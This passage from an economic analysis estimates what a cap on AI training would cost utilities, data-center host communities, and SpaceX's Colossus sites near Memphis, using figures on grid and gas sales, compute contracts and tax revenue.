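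The utilities' forecasts may be too high. Egan quotes Grid Strategies' caution that data centers are unlikely to need much more than 65 gigawatts through 2030. If so, the utilities' forecast of 90 gigawatts would overstate growth by about 40%. The 25-gigawatt excess is twice the central estimate of a cap's effect, so utilities that build for the full 90 gigawatts could lose more from data centers that are never built than from a cap on training.

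Speculative projects also make the queue of waiting customers look longer than it is. Developers often apply for connections at several places and build at only one. Howland (2026) reports in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* that James Burke, chief executive of Vistra, said this had inflated queues across the country, especially in Texas. Burke has a reason to reassure investors that the remaining demand is solid, but his statement also weakens the argument that other buyers would quickly replace a lost campus. Many of the waiting customers are AI data centers, and a cap could make some of them withdraw.

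Plants that supply a single site would gain least from the shortage. Companies chose on-site gas to avoid waiting for the grid, but under a cap, the owner of a plant with no grid connection couldn't sell its electricity to a waiting factory instead. The owner could move or resell the turbines, but would lose what it had spent on pipelines and foundations.

### Places that might not count it as a loss

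S&P Global reports that data centers could bring host communities jobs and tax revenue, but that opposition to them has been growing over electricity, affordability and the environment. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers on nearly all of them, and Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

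These votes show that some communities would be glad to see a campus canceled, but they are not a fair sample of the country, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. They also complicate any estimate of local losses from a cap, since a town that has already blocked a data center would not be losing it because of the cap.

Politics may stop more construction than a cap would. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned data centers face new risk after the elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That is more than twice the growth that utilities forecast for all US data centers by 2030, so developers would have left much of it unbuilt anyway. Adding the 191 gigawatts to the effect of a cap would count many of the same projects twice.

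Utility executives have noticed the change in mood. *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026) reports that they stopped promoting lists of planned data centers and began to stress how many other sources of growth they have. If a utility does have many other sources, a cap would do it little harm. This is easy to check by asking what share of its planned investment depends on data centers and how many years of minimum payments it has secured from them.

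Restrictions on new sites could even help the regions that already have large ones. If companies can't build elsewhere, the owner of an existing campus with a power supply has a better chance of finding new tenants after a cap.

### Memphis and its two training sites

SpaceX's two Colossus sites near Memphis, built for training, are partly in Tennessee and partly in Mississippi, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The two states therefore share the taxes and the pollution.

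With an overhead of 1.2 and an average draw of 70%, Colossus 1 uses roughly 2.5 terawatt-hours a year and Colossus 2 about 9.2. Colossus 2 has no grid power, so nearly four fifths of the electricity the two use brings the local utility no sales.

The table values grid electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and assumes that Colossus 1 gets all its power from the grid. For Colossus 2, it assumes that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units and that the turbines need 10 million of those units per megawatt-hour, so the fuel costs $40 per megawatt-hour.

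| What happens | Grid sales lost | Gas sales lost |
|---|---|---|
| A cap stops only final runs, and customers take the freed chips | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| A cap stops all development, and customers take half of the freed chips | $50 million a year | $110 million a year |
| Colossus 1 stands empty for six months | $90 million | 0 |
| Both sites stand empty for a year | $175 million | $370 million |

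The second row assumes that both sites use 60% of their computing for development, the average for frontier developers, so the load falls by 30%. SpaceXAI probably uses a larger share for development, which would make the loss bigger.

Lost sales overstate the harm to the Tennessee Valley Authority, because it would also avoid the cost of supplying the electricity. If that cost is $30 per megawatt-hour, the $175 million in the last row becomes a net loss of about $100 million. The utility might recover part of that loss by selling to other customers.

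SpaceX has much more to lose. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay it $15 billion a year through May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). That is almost 30 times the combined grid and gas sales in the last row. But the deal can be ended with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is safe at any moment. The two companies have since signed larger deals, whose terms may differ.

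For local governments, the tax base is a slower problem. Suppose they tax $10 billion of chips at 0.5% a year and reduce the chips' taxable value evenly to zero over five years. The chips bring in $50 million in the first year, $40 million in the second and nothing in the sixth. A community can keep that income only if the owner replaces the chips, even if all the old ones are still in use. If a cap gave owners less reason to buy new chips, tax revenue could fall while the buildings stayed full and electricity use didn't change.

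Anthropic has committed to a campus in West Virginia for much longer than 90 days. It has agreed to pay the cloud company Nscale $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts at the Monarch site, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*. But if Nscale is paid only as it delivers capacity, like Anthropic's three largest suppliers, a cap that took effect before the chips arrived could leave West Virginia with a long lease and an unfinished campus. Memphis would still have running machines and could look for someone else to use them.
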